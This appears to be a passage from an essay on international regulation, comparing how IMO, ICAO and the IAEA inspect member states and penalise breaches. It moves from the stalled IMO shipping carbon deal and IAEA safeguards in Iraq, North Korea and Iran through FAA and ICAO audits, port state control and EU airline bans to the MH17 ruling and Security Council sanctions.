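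The full committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026. It had reserved the last day for the postponed vote but spent it negotiating instead. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* reports that the talks failed, while Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the closing session approved a text. Both are accurate, because the text is only an outline for further talks. It replaces the two limits with a single one that would split in two at an unspecified later date. It also lets shipping companies invest in emission-cutting projects, and earn returns on them, instead of paying into the fund.

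If governments choose the weaker version, they would have to approve it in April 2027 and could adopt it that October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. They could not adopt it sooner because a substantial change must circulate for six months first. The rules would then enter into force about 16 months after adoption, in early 2029. Most of the delay so far has come from getting governments to a vote, and changing the objection procedure would not have prevented that.

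The drill rule cost little, and no government lost by it. The emissions framework would move money between countries and reduce demand for fossil fuels, which some of them sell. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations also argued in the November talks that compulsory payments fall outside the part of MARPOL the framework would amend. The objection resembles the reservations about commercial matters that many states made when they joined the organisation in the 1950s. Morocco repeated its reservation in 1980 when it accepted the deletion of the advisory clause.

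Pacific island states had wanted a flat levy on emissions and already regarded the framework as a compromise. After the December meeting Simon Kofe, a minister from Tuvalu, said they were prepared to take the matter to the International Court of Justice and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The courts could decide what states owe one another under existing law, but could not set a fuel standard for ships.

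## How the bodies came to inspect

The IAEA cannot legislate for its members, but it was the first of the three bodies to send inspectors. ICAO had been setting standards for about fifty years before it began checking whether every member followed them, and IMO took nearly as long to begin even voluntary audits. In terms of the control loop, both had until then issued control actions with very little feedback, most of it from governments reporting on themselves.

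### Safeguards for small reactors

The Statute of 1957 gave the IAEA the right to inspect the projects it assisted, but at first it assisted hardly any. Fischer, in an article for the agency's bulletin, recalls that for several years it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Uranium was plentiful, so few countries wanted the agency's. The United States inspected some of the nuclear material that crossed borders. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which had worked out its own system while the agency was still arguing about one, inspected some more. The rest was not checked.

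In 1960 the agency's General Conference voted on the principles of a safeguards system. The IAEA's *Atomic Safeguards* lists 43 states in favour. India, Indonesia, Iraq and several Soviet allies voted against. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which voted in favour, all later built nuclear weapons using plants outside the agency's safeguards. The United States offered four of its own reactors for inspection, presumably to show other countries that they had little to fear.

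The Board of Governors approved the first safeguards system on 31 January 1961, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards*. It covered only small research facilities and reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. Even a reactor just under that limit can make enough plutonium for several bombs a year. If a country used plutonium from an inspected reactor to breed more in a second reactor, safeguards did not apply to the new plutonium. This rule partly met India's 1956 complaint that safeguards would follow material for ever.

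The Board planned to review the system after two years, and in 1964 it extended the rules to large reactors. By then the Soviet Union had dropped its opposition to safeguards. A new general system followed in 1965, and extensions in 1966 and 1968 added plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel and factories that make new fuel (reprinted in NPT Briefing Book, *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026).

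Agreements under the 1965 system cover only particular items, such as a reactor or a shipment of fuel. A country could therefore run an inspected reactor and build a secret one next door without breaking any agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this kind.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. China tested its first bomb the following year. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the response to Kennedy's forecast, opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970.

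Under the NPT, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their nuclear weapons but promise to negotiate on disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In exchange, it can expect access to peaceful nuclear technology.

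A committee open to all the agency's members wrote the model for these "comprehensive" agreements in 1970 and 1971, and Finland's was the first to take effect, in February 1972. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants or pass commercial secrets to competitors. The committee therefore limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" inside declared plants. Inspectors mostly checked what a state had declared, although the state was required to declare everything.

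### How an inspection works

A hypothetical factory shows the method. It makes fuel for research reactors from highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent the isotope uranium-235.

The government first sends the agency a declaration with the factory's design and a list of all the nuclear material there. Inspectors walk through the building to compare it with the drawings. From then on, the government reports any nuclear material that enters or leaves.

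The inspectors then check the accounts much as an auditor checks a shop's stock. If the factory began the year with 120 kilograms of uranium-235, received 60 and shipped 50, its books should show 130 kilograms. Inspectors count the containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send small samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. If they find 129.2 kilograms, 0.8 kilograms is unaccounted for. The difference may be due to dust in the pipes, an error in the scales or theft.

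Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened the containers, and cameras monitor the storage area. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes accounting as the basic measure, which this kind of containment and surveillance complements. If a camera fails, the inspectors may have to measure everything again.

The agency judges a missing amount against what it calls a significant quantity, roughly what a country would need to make its first bomb. The quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so the figure allows for some waste in manufacture. The American physicist Thomas Cochran argued in the 1990s that both figures were several times too high for a skilled designer. The agency also considers how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon.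 It traditionally aimed to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, and the loss of low-enriched power station fuel within a year.

At the invented factory, 0.8 kilograms is a small fraction of 25, but the method works less well at very large plants. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would contain about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. A 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. For this reason, the agency and Japan run a laboratory at the plant, and instruments there measure the material continuously.

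### What Iraq did not declare

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and its comprehensive agreement took effect in 1972. Inspectors went about twice a year to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to check the fuel for its research reactors, and they always found all of it there. Some of this fuel, from France and the Soviet Union, contained highly enriched uranium.

After Israel bombed a reactor under construction at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq built up a secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of the work went on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also ordered a crash programme to extract enough uranium for one bomb from the fuel it had declared to the inspectors. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 stopped this before Iraq had extracted any.

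The secret programme became known only because Iraq lost the war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work as a condition of the ceasefire and let IAEA inspectors search anywhere. That June, inspectors near Falluja photographed lorries carrying huge electromagnets while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In September, guards kept another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand back documents about the weapons programme.

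The magnets were parts of calutrons, machines that use a magnetic field to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War, then abandoned the method because it used so much electricity. Foreign analysts and export control officials were mostly looking for centrifuges. Lilienthal's group had predicted that an agency that only inspected would struggle to find factories using methods unknown to it, but in Iraq the agency missed a method already described in published histories.

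Most of the failure, however, came from what the agency looked for. It correctly concluded that Iraq had not diverted the declared fuel, but its accounts could not show a factory that Iraq had left out. Governments had also given inspectors little else to work with. The agency had no satellites, member states rarely shared intelligence with it, and a government could reject individual inspectors. The comprehensive agreements allowed "special inspections" when a state's information was inadequate, but the agency had never used one to look at an undeclared site. In Leveson's terms, the agency's process model was false, and feedback could not correct the model because Iraq chose what the feedback covered.

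### North Korea refuses

The next case tested whether the agency could get into a site it already suspected. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, although the treaty allowed only 18 months. It then declared it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant at Yongbyon and had the particles analysed. The results pointed to several operations over about three years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

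In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, showed the Board American satellite photographs of two sites at Yongbyon that appeared to store nuclear waste. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work. Blix asked for a special inspection. The only precedent was in Romania, whose government had asked for one in 1992 to clear up questions about an experiment by its communist predecessors.

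The Board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March 1993 North Korea instead announced that it was leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice, but it suspended the decision a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Unlike in Iraq, the agency knew where to look, but its inspectors never got into either site.

### The Additional Protocol

The agency could make some improvements under the existing agreements, such as wiping surfaces at declared plants to collect particles, but it needed new legal powers for others. In May 1997 the Board approved a model text, the Additional Protocol, which a state signs in addition to its safeguards agreement.

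Under the Protocol a government must also tell the agency about its uranium mines, some of its exports, and activities that involve no nuclear material, such as manufacturing centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, and certain places elsewhere, usually with 24 hours' notice. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2019), the aim is to let the agency give assurance about both declared and undeclared activities. The Protocol also covers visas, because inspectors need long-term ones to prevent consulates from delaying short-notice visits.

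If Iraq had applied the Protocol in the 1980s, inspectors could have asked to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha. A calutron plant far from any declared site would have been harder to find, because the agency would still have needed a tip, a satellite image or a suspicious export to know where to go, and Iraq would presumably have lied in its reports.

States have been slow to accept the Protocol. Australia's took effect within seven months, but the United States signed in June 1998 and brought its Protocol into force only in January 2009, according to IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Thailand took twelve years. Algeria, Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia had signed but not brought theirs into force by the end of 2024. Iran signed in 2003 and stopped applying the Protocol in 2021.

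In mid-2025, 144 states had a Protocol in force, and 138 of them also had comprehensive agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In a statement to the Board in June 2026, the EU (2026) congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing their Protocols into force, which raises the totals to 146 states with a Protocol and 140 with both.

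The agency reaches a firmer conclusion about states that have accepted more safeguards. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field checks at more than 1,400 sites, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a summary of the agency's figures by the Egyptian news site Sada Elbalad. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states and sorted most of them as follows.

| Agreements in force | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
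|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with an original small quantities protocol | 11 | None |

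The remaining nine are the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel, Pakistan and Iran. The 11 states in the last row have little or no declared nuclear material. They signed a small quantities protocol, which suspends their duty to send the agency a first report on all their material and the agency's right to check it. The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and offered a stricter text, but each state has to agree to the change. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol only in 2024.

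The agency has also changed how it plans visits. For each state, its staff now list the possible routes to a bomb, including misusing declared plants and building secret ones, and estimate how long each would take. They give the most attention to routes that would take two years or less and to those that involve plutonium or highly enriched uranium. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the method left the number of field visits unchanged or lower, partly because the inspectorate had to stay within its existing resources.

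### Avianca flight 52 and the American assessments

Aviation had no international inspectors until the 1990s. The Chicago Convention requires each member to accept other members' certificates for aircraft and crews if the issuing state meets ICAO's minimum standards. For decades, governments simply assumed that other states met them.

On 25 January 1990 a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel near New York after controllers had kept it circling for more than an hour in bad weather. It crashed on Long Island, and 73 of the 158 people aboard died. The crew told controllers they were short of fuel but never declared an emergency. That December the newspaper Newsday ran a series on the poor safety records of some foreign airlines, and in June 1991 a congressional subcommittee held a hearing on how well their governments supervised them.

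The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, announced at the hearing that it would assess foreign regulators. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, reports that nine of the 15 countries the FAA had visited since August 1991 did not meet the international standards. Some had no inspectors for aircraft or flight operations, and some had no aviation regulations. Until then, the Department of Transportation had accepted a licence from an airline's home government as evidence that the airline was safe.

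About 300 foreign airlines held American licences, and the larger ones made some 900 flights a day to or from American cities. About 2 per cent of the FAA's 2,500 field inspectors worked on foreign airlines. They mostly checked the aircraft's markings and papers, and were instructed to use tact and diplomacy. In September 1990 a repair station reported a foreign airliner with many parts held together only by adhesive tape. The FAA had it removed from the country but did not check the airline's other aircraft.

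The GAO also found that the FAA was slow to share warnings. In January 1992 Canada grounded the Boeing 727s of TAESA, a Mexican airline, as an immediate threat to safety, and told the FAA. The FAA office responsible for the airline did not alert the other field offices until mid-April. In the meantime TAESA had four serious safety problems in the United States, including a take-off in which an aircraft barely cleared the treetops.

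The department refused licences to new airlines from the countries that failed, but let airlines that already had licences keep flying. Officials thought it unfair to stop airlines with a safety record, and feared that foreign governments would retaliate against American carriers. The programme became formal policy in 1992, and FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2018) dates the first public results to 1994.

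The Avianca crash drew attention to foreign oversight, but it was an odd case to base the programme on, because better Colombian inspectors might not have made the crew say "emergency". The nine failures were the stronger argument, because they showed that many members had been certifying their own compliance without anyone on their staff to check it.

### ICAO's audits

The FAA's visits put ICAO in an awkward position, because one member was judging others by ICAO's own standards and publishing the results. In 1995 ICAO's members approved a voluntary programme under which a government could ask ICAO to assess its regulator and receive a confidential report, but the states that most needed help did not have to ask for it. In 1998 the Assembly voted to replace the programme with regular, mandatory audits of every member, and the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began on 1 January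 1999.

The first audits covered crew licences, aircraft operations and airworthiness. From 2005 ICAO extended them to nearly all its safety standards, including those for air traffic control, airports and accident investigation. The auditors examine a country's regulator and do not rate airlines or aircraft. They check whether the country has an aviation law and employs enough qualified inspectors, and whether those inspectors follow up the problems they find.

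ICAO's audits give each country a percentage score called effective implementation. If 800 of the audit questions apply to a country and the auditors find 560 of its answers satisfactory, it scores 70 per cent. The world average in the mid-2020s was roughly 70 per cent, so governments were still failing nearly a third of the questions on average a quarter of a century after the audits began.

A country's ICAO score is a better guide to whether its government would notice a bad airline than to how many of its flights are unsafe. A good airline can operate under a weak regulator, and the percentage weighs all questions equally, so a missing procedure manual can count as much as a missing inspector. ICAO reports the most urgent problems separately, as significant safety concerns, and can publish these before a country has fixed them.

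An audit can also find a departure from ICAO's standards that the state never declared, but it covers only the time of the visit. ICAO moved to continuous monitoring in the 2010s, and governments now update their answers between visits, so ICAO again depends partly on what they report.

### IMO's audits

IMO's members copied much of this. Shipping's main weakness had long been its flag states, some of which registered large fleets but employed few surveyors to check them. In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and spilled heavy oil along the French coast, about a year after surveyors had renewed its certificates. The accident added to the pressure on flag states, but the audit scheme did not result from any single wreck. IMO's Council approved the idea in principle in June 2002, five months before another tanker, the Prestige, sank off Spain.

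The IMO Assembly adopted a voluntary audit scheme in December 2005, and the first audits took place in 2006. IMO sent a small team from other members' maritime administrations to any government that asked. The team compared the government's laws and practices with its duties as a flag, port and coastal state under the main conventions.

Governments made the audits mandatory from 1 January 2016 by amending the safety convention, MARPOL and other treaties through tacit acceptance. The IAEA had no such procedure for the Additional Protocol, and dozens of states were still outside it almost three decades after 1997.

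IMO publishes the findings in summaries that do not name the countries. The summaries have repeatedly described governments that had not put amendments into national law, or had not sent IMO the reports the treaties require. Another common finding is that some governments had handed ship surveys to classification societies, the private companies that do this work for many flag states, without checking how the companies did it. Tacit acceptance may have made the first problem worse, since a state can become bound by an amendment that its parliament has never looked at.

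The summaries omit names, so a shipowner or port inspector cannot use them to identify a bad flag state, but they do help IMO decide where to offer training. Inspectors who board foreign ships in port provide quicker feedback about individual ships, and they publish their results by flag.

### Consent

A "mandatory" audit still depends on the cooperation of the government being audited. ICAO and IMO agree the dates and scope with that government in advance, and their auditors see the offices and records it opens to them. They cannot force a country to admit them.

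In nuclear safeguards, governments defend this principle openly. Hiroshima for Peace quotes a draft final document from an NPT review conference that calls concluding an Additional Protocol "the sovereign decision of any State" but treats the Protocol as a legal obligation once in force. Brazil opposes making the Protocol the standard for safeguards because adopting it is voluntary. South Africa, which gave up its bombs before joining the NPT, wants every state to adopt the Protocol but also treats adoption as voluntary.

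Brazil's legal argument is reasonable, since a state that ratified the NPT promised to accept safeguards, but not whatever the Board later thought necessary. However, the agency can say less about a state's nuclear work when that state has agreed to fewer safeguards. The EU told the Board that only the Protocol lets the agency give credible assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear work.

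Some treaties have no inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with the Biological Weapons Convention, which relies on states to report on themselves. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was party to the convention, until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposal for verification, partly to protect companies' secrets. West Germany and Japan had similar worries about their own companies' secrets in 1970.

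The widest access any of the three bodies has had was in Iraq after 1991, where the Security Council imposed it on a country that had just lost a war. North Korea had suffered no such defeat, and in 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The New Indian Express' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (2026) reports that North Korea's nuclear programme is growing without any IAEA oversight.

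## What happens to those who break the rules

Neither IMO nor ICAO can fine anyone, and the IAEA can do little more than withdraw its own help. Most penalties come from states, which detain ships in their ports, ban airlines from their airspace and, through the UN Security Council, impose sanctions on one another. A penalty's effect therefore depends on what the offender needs from the states that apply it.

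### A clause from 1929

Port officials have been allowed to check foreign ships since at least 1929. Article 54 of that year's safety convention, reprinted in the *Merchant Shipping (Safety And Load Line Conventions) Act 1932*, let them verify that a ship carried a valid certificate. If necessary, they could also check that the ship matched its certificate closely enough to sail without danger to the people aboard. An officer who intervened had to explain why to the flag state's consul at once. The 1948 convention repeated the clause.

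For decades, ports made little use of their power to inspect foreign ships. The 1929 convention also told governments to treat one another's certificates as equal to their own, so an officer who checked whether a ship matched its certificate was doubting another government's word. Strict inspection was also bad for business, because a shipowner who expected delays in Rotterdam could send the cargo to Antwerp. And inspectors had fewer faults to find while most ships were registered in countries with large maritime administrations. From the 1950s, many owners moved their ships to registers such as Liberia's, which offered low taxes and cheaper crews.

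On 16 March 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker Amoco Cadiz lost its steering in heavy seas off Brittany and ran aground some twelve hours later. It spilled its whole cargo, about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil, and polluted more than 300 kilometres of the French coast. The ship had valid certificates. It was sailing from the Persian Gulf to Rotterdam, so French inspectors had no chance to board it.

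Several western European maritime authorities had just agreed to check living and working conditions on foreign ships, and the spill persuaded their governments to go further. In January 1982 fourteen authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), which took effect that July. It is an agreement between authorities rather than a treaty, and it added no safety rules. Its members promised to check foreign ships against existing conventions, follow the same procedure and share their results. Each was to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Since neighbouring ports were now equally strict, shipowners gained less by switching between them.

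Port inspections might not have prevented the wreck of the Amoco Cadiz. In 1984 an American judge found that its owner had neglected the steering gear, a fault that an inspector on a short visit could easily have missed.

### Inspection and detention

The agreement now has 28 members, from Canada to Romania, although Russia's membership has been suspended since 2022. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 16,474 inspections in 2025, or about 45 a day. Members once aimed to inspect a flat quarter of all ships, but they now choose ships by risk, based on factors such as age, type, flag and past inspections.

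The officer first checks the certificates and walks round the ship. To inspect further, the officer needs "clear grounds" under the safety convention. Maritime Cyprus' *Loss Prevention* (2025), an article for shipowners, gives two examples: evidence that the ship or its equipment falls well short of the conventions, and a master or crew who do not know the basic safety procedures. The officer may then ask the crew to start the emergency fire pump or lower a lifeboat.

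Officers found at least one fault in 9,879 of the 2025 inspections, or three in five. Fire safety accounted for 17 per cent of the faults and lifesaving equipment for 9 per cent. Usually the officer sets a deadline for the repair and lets the ship go. If the fault makes the ship unsafe to sail, the officer detains it, tells the flag state, and releases it after checking the repair. Officers detained ships 688 times in 2025, in 4.18 per cent of inspections. The detention rate has risen for two years, and the members could not trace the rise to any particular kind of fault.

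A detention can cost a shipowner more than a fine would, because the owner pays for the repair and loses the ship's earnings while it is held. The members also publish the result, so charterers and insurers can see it. Members can ban a repeatedly detained ship from all their ports, and they issued 19 such bans in 2025, up from 15 in 2024.

The members also use three years of inspections to place flag states on a white, grey or black list. The published limits correspond to a standard of seven detentions per hundred inspections, with an allowance for chance that matters most for small fleets.

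| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | Black list above | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | 140 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 433 | White |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 245 | 19 | 7.8% | 24 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | 15 | Black |

The standard is so lenient that Panama is on the white list even though its detention rate is well above the average. At seven per cent, its 5,731 inspections would have led to about 401 detentions. The allowance for chance is 32, so a flag with that many inspections qualifies if it has fewer than 369 detentions, and Panama had 338. The members plan to introduce a new method in July 2027.

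IMO's published audit summaries do not name countries, but the lists give governments a reason to care about the audits by tying them to a reward that IMO could not have offered itself. A ship can count as low-risk, and so expect fewer inspections, only if its flag state is on the white list and has shown that it underwent an IMO audit.

Eight other regional agreements and the US Coast Guard run similar systems. The largest, in the Asia-Pacific, carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. The Asia-Pacific detention rate fell while the European one rose.

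### Ships that stay out of port

Port state control works on owners whose ships need to use the ports. Even if a flag state supervises its ships badly, those that trade with Europe will eventually be inspected there. Falsely registered ships are harder to police. They claim the flag of a country that never registered them, sometimes with papers from a registry that does not exist. No government has surveyed such a ship or takes responsibility for it, so the port officer has no flag state to inform.

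The Paris MoU's chairman and secretary-general write that ships operating outside legitimate oversight increasingly pass its members' coasts without calling at a port, and so avoid inspection. Many of them carry oil from countries under sanctions. The Amoco Cadiz posed much the same danger to the coast, but it had a real flag state and an owner whom the French could sue. Under the law of the sea, a warship may board a ship without nationality on the high seas, but governments disagree about what they may do with it afterwards.

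### Countries that fail an assessment

Aviation officials do ground individual aircraft, but this is not a close equivalent of a port inspector's order to detain a ship. The heavier penalties in aviation apply to whole airlines, and often to every airline from one country.

When a foreign regulator fails the American assessment, the FAA puts the country in Category 2. Its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and American airlines may no longer sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023. As travel recovered from the pandemic, Mexican airlines could not open new American routes, while their American competitors could. The FAA had found fault with the Mexican regulator, not the airlines, but the airlines' losses put pressure on the Mexican government to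 fix the regulator's failings. India regained its rating in 2015, after little more than a year, by hiring more inspectors.

The European Union bans airlines it considers unsafe from its airspace. In January 2004 a Boeing 737 operated by the Egyptian company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea after taking off from Sharm el-Sheikh, killing all 148 people aboard, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had barred the airline from its airspace in 2002 on safety grounds, but few of the passengers can have known this. In August 2005 a Colombian charter aircraft crashed in Venezuela and killed 160 people, nearly all of them from the French island of Martinique. That December the EU passed a law creating a common list of banned airlines, and in March 2006 it published the first list, which named more than 90.

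Under this law, a ban applies in every member state, so an airline can no longer be shut out of one country and keep flying from its neighbour. The European Commission decides on bans after consulting national experts, and it can ban all the airlines that a country certifies. Ticket sellers must also tell passengers which airline will operate their flight. The list of banned airlines includes many that have never flown to Europe, to warn travellers who might use them elsewhere. The EU banned every Indonesian airline in 2007 and lifted the last of those bans in 2018, as Indonesia's oversight improved.

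Neither programme needs ICAO's permission. The Americans and Europeans decide for themselves whether another state meets the minimum standards, and if it doesn't, they need not accept its certificates. They can do this because airlines badly want to fly to cities like New York and Paris. A small country served by only one foreign airline would mostly hurt itself by banning that airline.

### The penalties in the Chicago Convention

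ICAO has its own penalties, but states have hardly ever used them. Under Article 84, its Council decides disputes over the convention that the parties cannot settle by negotiation. The parties may not vote, but either side can appeal to the International Court of Justice. If the Council finds an airline in breach of a final decision, Article 87 requires every member to close its airspace to that airline. Article 88 requires the Assembly to suspend the voting rights of a state in default.

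Governments brought fewer than a dozen disputes to the Council in its first 75 years, including India's complaint against Pakistan in 1952 and Qatar's against four of its neighbours in 2017. All were settled or lapsed before the Council ruled on the substance. The Assembly seems never to have suspended a state's vote under Article 88. States more often lose their votes for not paying their dues, under a different article.

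The ICAO Council's first ruling on the substance of a dispute between states concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard. Australia and the Netherlands brought the case against Russia in 2022 under Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members had added the article after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Russia walked out of the proceedings in 2024. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken its obligations.

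TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* gives the Russian side of what followed. On 30 June 2025 ICAO's Council called on Russia to negotiate reparations with Australia and the Netherlands. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September and filed its written case on 29 June 2026. Its foreign ministry objects that the Council's members represent governments and are not independent judges. This is true, and the convention's drafters chose that arrangement, but the objection would apply equally to any Council ruling, including one in Russia's favour. Russia also objects that the Council relied on a Dutch-led investigation instead of holding its own.

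Under Article 86, an appeal suspends a Council decision unless the decision is about whether an airline is following the convention. The MH17 ruling is about a government, so Russia has not had to act on it while the Court considers the case. The appeal was still before the Court in November 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). The Court's judgments are binding, but the Court has no direct means of enforcing them, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant points out.

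Russia has meanwhile faced political consequences in ICAO's elections, where other members could vote against it without invoking any article of the convention. It lost its seat on the Council in 2022. In November 2026 it did not stand for one after Ukraine, the United States and European governments jointly opposed it, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

### From the IAEA to the Security Council

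The IAEA's route is longer, because its Board of Governors has only mild penalties of its own and must report a breach to the Security Council. The board can withdraw the agency's help, as it did with more than 20 technical projects in Iran in 2007, and suspend a state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, which requires nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

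The Council acted quickly enough against Iraq in 1991, when none of its five permanent members wanted to protect it. It was less decisive with North Korea, imposing sanctions only after the country tested missiles and a bomb in 2006. Iran has been through the whole procedure twice.

The Board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, over an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. The Council told Iran to halt some of its activities and, when it did not, imposed a series of sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement with the Council's five permanent members and Germany, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and the Council lifted the sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. By February 2021 Iran had stopped keeping its commitments, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*.

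On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The United States soon joined in. Neither country acted on a decision of the Board or the Security Council, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls the strikes illegal.

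The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants and ended most inspections. The agency withdrew its staff by the end of June for their safety, and the Iranian parliament passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran's reason was that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

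Before the war, the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for ten weapons after some further enrichment. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of this stockpile remain at one site but has not been able to check. The bombing left inspectors knowing much less about the uranium Iran already had.

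### The return of the sanctions

The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 agreement allowed the old sanctions on Iran to return without the usual risk of a veto. Any party to the agreement could complain of "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could block new sanctions on Iran but not the return of the old ones. Tacit acceptance at IMO works similarly, since a deadlock there also lets the measure take effect. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

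Russia and China consider the move legally flawed and have obstructed the bodies meant to enforce it. A year later the Council's sanctions committee had no chair and no panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The Greek news site Enikos reports that the two countries vetoed a US resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although it had 11 votes in favour. The sanctions, which include an arms embargo and a freeze on Iranian assets, formally remain in force, but their effect depends on how many governments apply them.

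The sanctions also set back inspections. In early September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo to resume full inspections. The agreement stalled once the sanctions returned, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*. Iran did let inspectors into some undamaged sites that November, including a research reactor in Tehran (Daily Sabah's *IAEA inspectors return to Iranian nuclear sites*, 2025). Access shrank again when another war began on 28 February 2026.

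### The second referral

The Board did not vote to refer its June 2025 finding to the United Nations until 9 September 2026. The Statute requires a report but sets no deadline. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, lists the meetings at which the Board put off the referral to give Iran more time: September and November 2025, and March and June 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against.

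The Security Council discussed the matter on 27 October. Russia and China voted against putting it on the agenda but lost by 11 votes to 2, and they could not block it because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. They can still veto any new measure against Iran, and most observers expected the referral to change little. It did formally put Iran's breach before the only body that can impose sanctions on every state's behalf. But the Board had given Iran fifteen months, and by the time the Board acted, the sanctions a referral might have led to were already back.

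Iran denies any breach and blames the dispute over access on the attacks. Its ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible". Its mission in Vienna has argued that inspectors' findings could help an enemy choose targets, and in late 2026 the head of its atomic energy organisation said the agency could not demand inspections until it condemned the strikes. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) quotes both in order to argue against them. The worry about targets is hard to dismiss, because two nuclear-armed states bombed Iran, starting the day after a Board vote. But it does not explain why Iran also kept inspectors out of plants that nobody had attacked, and the attacks cannot excuse the uranium traces, which the agency had been asking about since 2018.

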